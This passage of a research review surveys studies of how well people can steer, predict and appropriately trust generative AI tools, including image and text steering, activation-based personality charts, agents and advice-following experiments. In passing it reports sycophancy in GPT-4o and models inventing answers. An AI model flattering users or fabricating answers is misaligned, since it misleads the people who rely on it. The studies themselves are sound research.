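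A later experiment by Jahani and colleagues replaced the target image with a written brief. In the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary clients, such as a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. The newer model helped much more here, by 0.57 standard deviations, but prompts accounted for only about 7 per cent of the gain, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Silent rewriting made no clear difference either, with an estimated improvement of 3 per cent and an interval from −6 to 12. Exact steering matters less when many different logos would satisfy the brief. The scoring was also rougher. A language model compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and when the researchers tried to check such comparisons against human opinion, people disagreed with one another too much for the check to be conclusive. A modest benefit from better prompts could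 easily have gone undetected.

### Half of what?

One experiment attributes 48 per cent of the difference between two groups of people using two models to better prompts. In the other, a program with no knowledge of the target achieves 52 per cent of the improvement between one person's first and best pictures. These percentages are shares of different quantities, so they could both be true of the same users.

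The effect of better prompts in the replication task was also small in absolute terms, at half of 0.19 standard deviations, or a little over 0.09. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prompt written for DALL-E 3 would beat one written for DALL-E 2 about 53 per cent of the time, with both running on DALL-E 3. Like the 62 per cent from the five-attempt study, this suggests that better prompting helps only a little, although the two figures compare different things and their sizes can't be compared directly.

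Jahani and colleagues also used different targets, taken from stock-image sites, so possibly neither model could match them very closely. The gain they found from using DALL-E 3 may therefore come from its ability to draw more kinds of picture (producibility), from following prompts better (steerability), or from both.

Having a language model rewrite prompts without seeing the target helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. The difference in scoring probably explains much of this. Vafa and colleagues counted only the best picture from each batch of rewrites, and counted the improvement as zero if none of them beat the first picture. Jahani and colleagues averaged over all prompts. Rewriting without seeing the target can make the results more varied, so that the best picture gets closer to the target while the typical one gets further away. This may help a user who generates a batch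 of pictures and keeps one, but it is a nuisance for a user who wants the next picture to include the correction they just asked for.

On this reading, the wording of a prompt has a modest effect on average, chance has a large effect on any single picture, and much of the apparent improvement comes from picking the best result.

### Steering text

Text was also hard to steer in a smaller study by Vafa and colleagues, even though users can write down exactly what they want. The study gave 62 people an ordinary news headline and a stylised version written by a language model. Participants had five attempts to get the same model to turn the first into the second. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raters were very satisfied with 17 per cent of the results. They judged the last attempt closer to the stylised headline than the first attempt 47 per cent of the time, which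 is no better than chance.

Participants couldn't use any word that appeared in the goal headline but not in the original. This kept them from dictating the answer, as people may do in real life, so the result is better evidence about conveying style or tone than about conveying content. One goal headline ended with a "Critical Analysis" of an actor's "Artistic Evolution". The participant's first prompt produced a "Critical Examination" of the same "Artistic Evolution". After four more prompts, each longer than the last, the model returned "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage", which was further from the goal.

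Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, study how such rewrites go wrong. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so a text is a point in four-dimensional space and a request is an arrow from the original text to the goal. A model's rewrite can go too far or not far enough along the arrow, which they call miscalibration, or it can move sideways from it, which they call a side effect.

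Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.6 with no change in formality. The rewrite scores 0.5 on both. The steering error is the straight-line distance from the rewrite to the goal, √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested increase of 0.3, or about 0.33. The measure of side effects is the unrequested 0.2 change in formality divided by the total distance moved, √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.71.

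That side-effect score is close to the best median in the main test, 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B. The typical rewrite moved about as far in directions nobody had asked for as in the direction requested. Larger models were better at judging how far to go, but had nearly as many side effects. Requests that went against common associations, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, were especially difficult. The side effects remained severe when Chang and colleagues tried other prompts with a smaller Llama model, including ones that told it to change nothing else.

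When the small model produced four rewrites and only the one closest to the goal was kept, the median error was lower than for a single rewrite from GPT-4.1, the best of the larger models on this measure. This is nearly direct evidence of a steerability gap, because the model can produce the better text but seldom does. Generating more rewrites is an inefficient way to close the gap, since each doubling of their number lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Further training on the steering error helped more, at least for a small model handling two attributes, but side effects persisted. The requests came from templates and the newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so the figures may not hold for today's systems or for people who can see a rewrite and say what is wrong with it.

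Telling a model how its output missed the request doesn't always correct the problem. In *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a program asked small open models for a story with a given level of formality from 0 to 1. If the story missed, the program replied with the requested level and the level it had received. Even with this feedback, the stories often overshot the target. None of the three models could reach the full range of formality within five turns without worked examples in the request, but two could when given five examples.

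Control also varied a lot between tasks. Gemma 3 4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for a string of a certain length, but poor at matching a requested level of formality. Among the image models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the best was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for 0 to 20 copies of an object on a white background. Large commercial models are probably better at all of these tasks. Even so, a user who finds that a tool gets lengths exactly right has learned little about how well it handles tone.

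### Newer image models

The image models in both large experiments are out of date. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests successors such as GPT-Image-2.5, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2. Many recent systems can take an existing picture along with an instruction, which should make steering easier because the user can ask for a correction without starting from scratch.

The evidence on steerability so far is mixed. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026), one model played the user. It compared a target chart, geometric diagram or photograph with the latest picture and wrote corrections for an image model, for up to ten turns. With Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana as the image model, the pictures tended to get closer to the target. With GPT-Image-1.5, extra turns made almost no difference or made the pictures worse. When GPT-5.2 wrote the corrections for GPT-Image-1.5,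 the final picture was worse than the first in about a third of games. Impatience or vague wording probably don't fully explain this, because GPT-5.2 doesn't get bored and can include coordinates in its corrections.

Three language models did the scoring, including the two that had written the corrections, and they agreed only weakly with human judges, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The targets also came from outside the image models, as in the stock-image experiment.

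When Hakimov and colleagues limited each message to 10 tokens, the first pictures were sparse and the corrections visibly helped. With 200 tokens, the final pictures were better but had improved less, because the first ones were already detailed. A low rate of improvement can therefore reflect good first pictures rather than poor steering. That can't explain the result from the five-attempt study, where raters disliked most of the pictures and there was plenty of room to improve.

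*Edit-R2* (2026) tests image models on sequences of three edits to the same picture. GPT-Image-1's average score across the paper's three measures fell from 67.6 on the first edit to 58.5 on the third, and Nano Banana 2's fell from 70.0 to 62.3. The later edits are harder, which may explain part of the decline, but a user who refines a picture step by step faces the same difficulty.

People do notice the better control. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of texture design, many participants praised Nano Banana for following their instructions when they could describe what they wanted. They struggled when they couldn't, and some felt that prompting "can only express what is already in my head".

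### Choosing instead of describing

Most people can recognise a picture they want more easily than they can describe it. Vafa and colleagues based a steering method on this. The user writes one prompt, and the tool shows two variations on the resulting picture. The user picks one or keeps the current picture, and the process repeats for four rounds.

The variations come from changing the noise from which the model starts. If z is the noise behind the current picture and ε is fresh noise, the new starting point is

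z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

When s is small, the new picture resembles the old one, and when s is 1, it starts from entirely new noise. The denominator keeps the overall amount of noise the same. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to choose s for each round. Training consisted of 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program always chose the picture closest to a goal.

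They then tested the method on 500 people, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DreamSim scores. Some of the goal images came from ordinary captions, and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

| Steering method | Captions: average gain | Captions: last beats first | Tiles: average gain | Tiles: last beats first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
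| Choosing, without training | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, with training | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The trained version's average gain was more than twice the gain from rewriting prompts. The advantage looks real, but the standard errors are large, so "double" is only a rough figure. The comparison also favours choosing between suggestions, because users who disliked both could keep their current picture, while those who wrote a bad final prompt were stuck with the result. A "go back" button might therefore provide some of the same benefit. The program that made the choices in training also used DreamSim, so the method was trained on the measure later used to score it.

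Later work supports the general idea with other techniques. In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026), participants rated drawing on a picture higher than text alone for refining it. Text was particularly frustrating for changing one small area, which often took repeated trial and error.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows users questions they can answer by choosing a picture. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" might choose between a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The tool keeps a list of the user's requirements, which the user can edit, and selects each question to reduce uncertainty about the remaining requirements as much as possible. In a study, 128 people who chose their own tasks rated the match between the picture and their intention 19.8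 per cent higher with this tool than with ordinary prompting.

Those ratings are harder to interpret than the distance to a goal image. The equation for the steerability gap assumes that the user's scoring, r, stays fixed while they work, but Wen and colleagues report that the questions also helped people discover preferences they hadn't been able to put into words. A higher rating may therefore mean that the picture came closer to what the user originally wanted, or that the user's preferences shifted toward the available pictures.

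## Predictability: whether users can foresee what a model will do

Predictability is how accurately users can foresee what a model will do. Someone who picks between two pictures can see what they will get, but someone who types a prompt or gives an agent a task has to guess. A tool can be predictable without being steerable, and vice versa.

Suppose a company has instructed its image tool not to produce copyrighted material. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, and the tool refuses. After a few refusals, the user can confidently predict the next one. But as long as the tool follows the instruction, the user can't get the picture by rewording the request, even if the model could draw it.

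An agent can do what a user asks and still surprise them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), a study of people using agents for the first time, one participant asked an agent called Manus for a slide deck. Manus produced one, but the participant hadn't expected it to build the slides in HTML, the code behind web pages.

Poor foresight does little harm when users can look at the result and try again, but it matters more when they have to decide in advance whether to hand over a task.

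### Guessing from a few examples

People can't test a tool on everything they might use it for. They try a few things and infer what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalization function. If f is the model, x a new question and x′ a question the person has seen it answer, then b(x | x′, f) is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get x right. The answer to x′ has changed their mind by

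Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

In an online survey, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy. For most random pairs of questions, no respondents changed their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs for which they would.

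BERT's predictions suggest that wrong answers change people's beliefs more often than right ones. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to raise expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably lowered them. This is a sensible way to judge people, who usually fail at hard things if they fail at easy ones. It worked less well for Llama-2 70B, which calculated an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. The model also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

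A more capable model can therefore do worse on the questions people choose to ask it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both get all arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user asks the first model only arithmetic questions, but concludes that the second is good at mathematics and asks it questions in all three subjects. With ten questions per subject, the first model gets 10 out of 10 and the second gets 20 out of 30.

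The second model is less accurate, but it answered ten more questions correctly. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts k points, the second model scores 20 − 10k and the first scores 10. The user is worse off with the second model only if k is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

The researchers then compared eight real models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more than 50 per cent likely to be right, but worst for a user who required 99 per cent. The eight scores for the more cautious user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so their order could easily be due to chance. These scores roughly measure how much people doubted each model on the questions it got wrong.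 People would have given every model a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on those questions, and this overconfidence is better established than GPT-4's last place.

These models are now old, and the survey asked about an unnamed model. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, so users have fewer failures to learn from.

Even when people see an AI fail, they may not learn which of its abilities are correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

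*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more encouraging experiment, in which 577 US adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, but average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw failures on complex ones (25 cents).

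Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can work with a tool whose strengths differ from a human's if the pattern is clear, as it is with a calculator. The pattern was unusually clear here because all the failures were at one end of the range and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Users would find it much harder to anticipate Llama's failure on one of two nearly identical football puzzles.

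The bids also changed less than the tool's performance. A risk-neutral person who expected the same success rate to continue would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents, while the actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts in the bidding round, so they may also have doubted their ability to use the tool.

### Expecting the model to choose as they would

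Many tasks that people delegate, such as deciding how much to give to charity, have no correct answer, so users have to foresee what the model will choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave people a series of decisions involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. Participants made each choice themselves and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice.

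The researchers describe both errors in one equation:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × bias

The bias is the model's choice minus the average human choice. Someone who predicts perfectly has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose the average person would give away $3 out of $10, the user would give $5 and the model gives $6, so the bias is $3. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the user predicts that the model will give (0.5 × $5) + (0.5 × $3) + (0.2 × $3) = $4.60.

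Such errors can lead people to delegate too much. Suppose the AI always chooses what suits the average person, and a user's taste differs from the average by θ. In the paper's model, this user loses θ² by delegating but expects to lose (1 − ρ)²θ². If ρ is 0.5, they foresee only a quarter of the loss. People with very unusual tastes may make better decisions about delegating, because even a quarter of their loss is enough to deter them.

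Participants with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate in their predictions. When He and colleagues had participants predict other people's choices instead, participants projected their own preferences about as much but were substantially more accurate. The researchers think newer models may come closer to what people expect on average, but that people will still project their own preferences. If users with different tastes each expect the same output to match their own, most will be wrong.

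### Predicting a chatbot's manner

Users who write standing instructions for a chatbot have to predict how it will behave over a whole conversation. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, participants predicted how much it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and humor.

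The researchers compared these predictions with measurements from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The team had a small Llama model answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and then under instructions to be detached, and subtracted the average activations of the second set from those of the first. The difference is a direction, v, that represents empathy. If a is the activation at the last token of a participant's instructions, the empathy score is

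s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

which measures how far a extends in that direction. The team then rescaled the scores so that people could compare traits.

Participants' predictions correlated with the chatbot's scores on all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, including a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Participants therefore had a reasonable idea of which instructions would produce a warmer chatbot. But they misjudged the level of 11 of the 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than it scored, and to be less sycophantic (inclined to flatter) and much less serious.

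About half the participants saw a chart of the scores before chatting. They rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they didn't revise their instructions more often than the others, end up with a measurably different chatbot, or feel better able to predict it. They reported more trust afterwards, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for the others. This is only weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because the change in trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because people trusted the chatbot more without any sign that they understood it better.

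In a May 2026 follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn examined how behaviour drifts during a conversation. They gave 246 people ready-made instructions for two chatbots, a helpful assistant and a bold character willing to role-play. For each chatbot, participants read the instructions, rated six traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again.

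Ten minutes of conversation did not correct people's expectations in the first session, when nobody saw a chart. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error before chatting was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-player. After chatting, it was 0.64 and 0.69, measured against each chatbot's average score over the conversation. The error also rose when the researchers used the starting scores as the standard both times.

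In the second session, one group saw a chart of the starting scores, another saw a chart that updated after every message, and a third saw no chart. Having a chart reduced the error by 0.36 standard deviations, and the updating chart reduced it by 0.32 more than the fixed one. The benefits were mostly for the role-player. By the end of the study, people who never saw a chart had become 0.41 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, in their ability to predict the chatbot, but they were no more accurate. The people who saw charts showed no such rise in confidence.

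### Whether activations are the right standard

The case for using activations is that they might reveal inclinations that a model's text doesn't. For example, a model might be inclined to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, and someone who judges only by its reply could miss this.

But both studies count users as wrong whenever they disagree with the activations, even if they have judged the replies correctly. One participant in the follow-up asked the role-player for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant found it "very kind and empathetic" and rated its empathy as high as possible. The empathy score from its activations was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues treat the mismatch as the largest possible error for that trait, although they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. For someone who wants to know how a chatbot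 will treat them, the participant's rating seems a better guide than the chart.

In another conversation, the score moved sharply toward unempathetic after a participant asked about retirement savings. That participant did find the chatbot "robotic and uncaring", so activations can match users' impressions. Still, a plain answer to a financial question doesn't necessarily lack empathy.

The follow-up's validation shows that the scores reflect what the instructions ask for, but not that they match how people would judge the replies. The scores closely tracked the level of each trait that the researchers had requested in artificial instructions, and three people confirmed that the instructions expressed roughly those levels.

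The first study's scores were less reliable. They tracked the requested level of hallucination (making things up) only weakly, and shorter instructions scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning. Instructions designed to express each trait as strongly as possible set the top of its scale, but participants had no way of knowing this. Someone who gave an honest chatbot nine out of ten could have "overestimated" its honesty just by using the scale differently. The correlations are less vulnerable to this problem than the count of 11 misjudged traits.

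The comparison between charts also favours people who saw the scores, because the correct answers came from those scores. Karny and colleagues point out that participants still had to combine them over a whole conversation, but estimating the average of a series on a chart is much easier than inferring it from text. A fairer test would ask users to predict something specific, such as whether the chatbot will criticise a bad business plan, and then have people who haven't seen the chart judge its replies.

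### Why models surprise people

These tools surprise users partly because they converse like people. Seymour and colleagues interviewed Copilot users, some of whom thought they should phrase a request as they would to a person. A coworker can often fill the gaps in a vague request from shared experience, or ask about them, but one agent user in the study by Shome and colleagues said of the tool that "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

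Not everyone treats the tool as a person, though. The Copilot users most commonly thought of it as a search engine that summarised its results, which was close to how it worked.

Another source of unpredictability is the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions to the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* surveyed 109 people and found that 43.1 per cent knew such instructions existed, 45 per cent had suspected it and 11.9 per cent had no idea. Someone who doesn't know about them may think a rule the company could change is a fixed limitation of the model. One respondent said that having innocent requests refused made them curious about the system prompt.

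In the same survey, 89 per cent of respondents wanted at least some transparency about system prompts, and 79 per cent wanted some influence over them. Respondents also saw drawbacks, with 73 per cent accepting that publishing the prompts could create security risks. The most popular form of disclosure was the complete text, with 27 per cent of answers, followed by a summary, with 23 per cent.

Disclosure would help explain some surprises afterward, but it may not help users much with prediction. Participants in the activation follow-up made quite inaccurate predictions, at least by the researchers' standard, even though they had read the chatbot's instructions and passed a comprehension check. Commercial prompts are also much longer. The nine published by Anthropic and collected for the survey averaged 11,714 characters.

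Companies can also change a system prompt at any time without retraining the model. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line telling its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Three days later, it added a similar line. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to quickly reduce the model's sycophancy. Even if such changes improve a model, what a user learned about it last week may no longer apply. The Copilot users who expected the same answer to a repeated question apparently hadn't considered that the system could change.

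Long conversations add to the uncertainty because everything said so far affects the next reply. In simulations for the activation follow-up, a single message designed to draw out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by an average of 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1. Across all traits, the role-player's scores shifted by an average of 0.25 and the assistant's by 0.23. Ten-minute chats can't show what happens over weeks with an AI companion, or in a long agent job where software has condensed the original request.

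### First-time users of agents

Users who wrongly predict what an agent will do can face a long wait or an action they didn't want. Shome and colleagues had 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Operator has since become part of ChatGPT's agent, so some of the specific problems may be out of date.

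Many participants hesitated over their first prompt because they couldn't tell how much work the agent would do in response. The researchers call this "prompt gambling". Some tried to stay in control by giving the agent only the first step, but it treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, detailed prompts to keep it on track.

Some of the surprises were pleasant. One participant expected to have to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did all the research itself.

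Participants also misunderstood what the agent was asking them to do. Operator asked some of them to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides, but they thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. People who misread a failure this way may misjudge what the agent can do.

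They nevertheless rated the agents' usability highly, with average scores for each combination of agent and task ranging from 69.8 to 90.6 out of 100. The researchers think that novelty may have raised the scores, and they had chosen simple tasks that they knew the agents could do. Several participants still wanted a way to pause or stop the agent while it worked, including one who had called it "very comprehensive and thorough".

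## Overtrust: accepting outputs and judging one's own performance

Some of the first-time agent users didn't notice that their agent had stopped working. Wrong answers can be even easier to miss because they usually look like right ones.

As with the lost family photographs, a bad outcome doesn't prove overtrust. Accepting an error counts as overtrust only if the user had a reason to expect the error or could have found it with reasonable effort. The reason might be the tool's record on similar tasks, or a conflict with something the user remembers. Finding the error might take only a sum they can do in their head.

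Experimenters know the correct answers, so they can easily tell when participants accept errors. They usually find it harder to tell whether the participants should have been suspicious.

### Confidence that users don't see

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about how likely its answer is to be right. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the model gives each option a probability, and it tends to be right more often when the option it chooses has a high probability. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people could judge a model's accuracy from the text alone.

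In their experiments, 301 people in the United States read questions together with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered difficult exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers scored both the people's estimates and the models' own probabilities in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts the estimates into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

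ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of estimates in bin m and N is the total. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 36 of them (60 per cent) are. They give another 40 a 50 per cent chance, and 20 are right. Their error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

The other score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60. People's calibration error was also much larger, and on the exam questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

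That overconfidence partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues sampled questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of them right and PaLM2 50 per cent. Someone who knew how well these models did on ordinary questions would probably have looked overconfident here. The choice of questions explains less of the low AUC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers. AUC also matters more in practice, because a user who took 20 points off every estimate might be better calibrated but would still not know which answers to check.

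Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. These openings had no connection to the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people's estimates came much closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since nobody used a tool that hedged reliably. People who had learned that the hedges were reliable might have responded to them more strongly.

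Even with matching wording, people's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Participants mostly lacked the expertise to find a better answer, even when they knew the model's was doubtful. Their estimates were too high, so they did trust the models too much, but accepting the models' answers was still reasonable. If they had had a textbook, wording that expressed doubt would have given them a reason to look up the answer.

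### Following faulty advice

Puzzles that people can check for themselves make a better test. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat alone would cost $1.10.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles of this type over three experiments. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it return, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

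In Study 1, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. The averages for people with the chatbot include the nearly half of puzzles on which they did not consult it. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and faulty advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

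Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was one that people tend to give on their own. Someone who had already decided on 10 cents before seeing the chatbot's identical answer would count as having surrendered. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

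Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their confidence averaged 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who received more faulty advice were not significantly less confident.

Participants who expressed more trust in AI were more likely to follow faulty advice. Trust may have led to these errors, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so finding the chatbot helpful may have raised their trust.

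In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the faulty advice they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

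Some of this was overtrust by the standard of reason or means. Many participants had the means to catch the errors, since checking the bat-and-ball answer takes one addition. Across the three experiments, people who rejected faulty advice found the correct answer nearly three-quarters of the time. Participants who received feedback also had reason to doubt the chatbot, because they could notice that they kept losing points by following it. They still accepted more than half of its wrong answers, though with only seven puzzles they had little time to learn from the feedback.

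### When relying on a fallible tool pays

Relying on a source that is sometimes wrong can still be sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, a person with access to it can expect to solve

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) per cent.

This exceeds the 45.8 per cent that people scored alone if p is greater than (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36 per cent. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so access to it raised the average score by around five points even though the experimenters had sabotaged it. Someone used to an ordinary chatbot would have expected it to be right much more often, and had no reason to suspect hidden instructions.

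The same calculation for Study 3 gives different thresholds:

| | Alone | Correct advice | Faulty advice | Access pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, paid with feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who were trying harder solved more puzzles on their own, so bad advice could lower their scores more. With a chatbot that was right half the time, they did about as well as they would have without it, whereas the control group gained about seven points. The thresholds for Study 3 are rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone. That uncertainty alone means the 53 per cent threshold could be anywhere from 34 to 71 per cent.

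The calculation shows that having the chatbot available can be worthwhile, but not that users should accept every answer. A user who consults it on every puzzle and spends ten seconds checking each answer would do better than under either policy. Whether the check is worth ten seconds depends on the consequences of a mistake, and Study 1 had no penalty for mistakes.

### Questions chosen to fool the model

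Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out this defence by using a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer each of six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a model trained largely on online text would make up an answer.

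In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time with AI available. In a replication, the rate fell from 44 to 3 per cent, and in later experiments without payment, it fell from between 17 and 35 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent. Across the unpaid conditions that measured accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 per cent for people with AI. Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

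Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In Study 3, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this at every question. Declining to answer neither gained nor lost money, so they could have avoided any loss by declining all six questions. With AI available, they got 16 per cent right, declined 8 per cent and got 76 per cent wrong, losing an average of 6 cents a question. Without AI, the average loss was half a cent.

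Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know this, since the survey never named the model or told them which answers were wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest questions but were often right on the others. A participant who used one of these models at home had good reason to expect correct answers. The study's design penalized relying on the model, but that doesn't make relying on it unreasonable.

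A fall in "I don't know" answers is not by itself a sign of overtrust either, since giving people an encyclopedia would have the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether these answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, the fall mostly shows that people use answers when they have them.

Two other results are better evidence of overtrust. The gap between 27.5 and 9.2 per cent means that AI turned at least 18 in every 100 answers from right to wrong. Some participants must therefore have dropped an answer that they remembered or could have guessed correctly, and the clash with their own memory gave them some reason to doubt the AI. That reason may have been weak, because someone who is only 30 per cent sure of a colour and thinks that chatbots are usually right should probably go with the chatbot.

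The payments gave participants no information about the model's accuracy, yet in Study 3 people who stood to lose money asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got more answers right. Payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI in that experiment, so the improvement probably came from relying less on the advice. At least some participants seem to have had doubts that they ignored when mistakes didn't cost them money. The study didn't record whether participants looked anything up, the obvious way to check the advice.

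The AI's advice worked the same way whether or not participants had to ask for it. In Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, the share of unpaid participants who declined to answer fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

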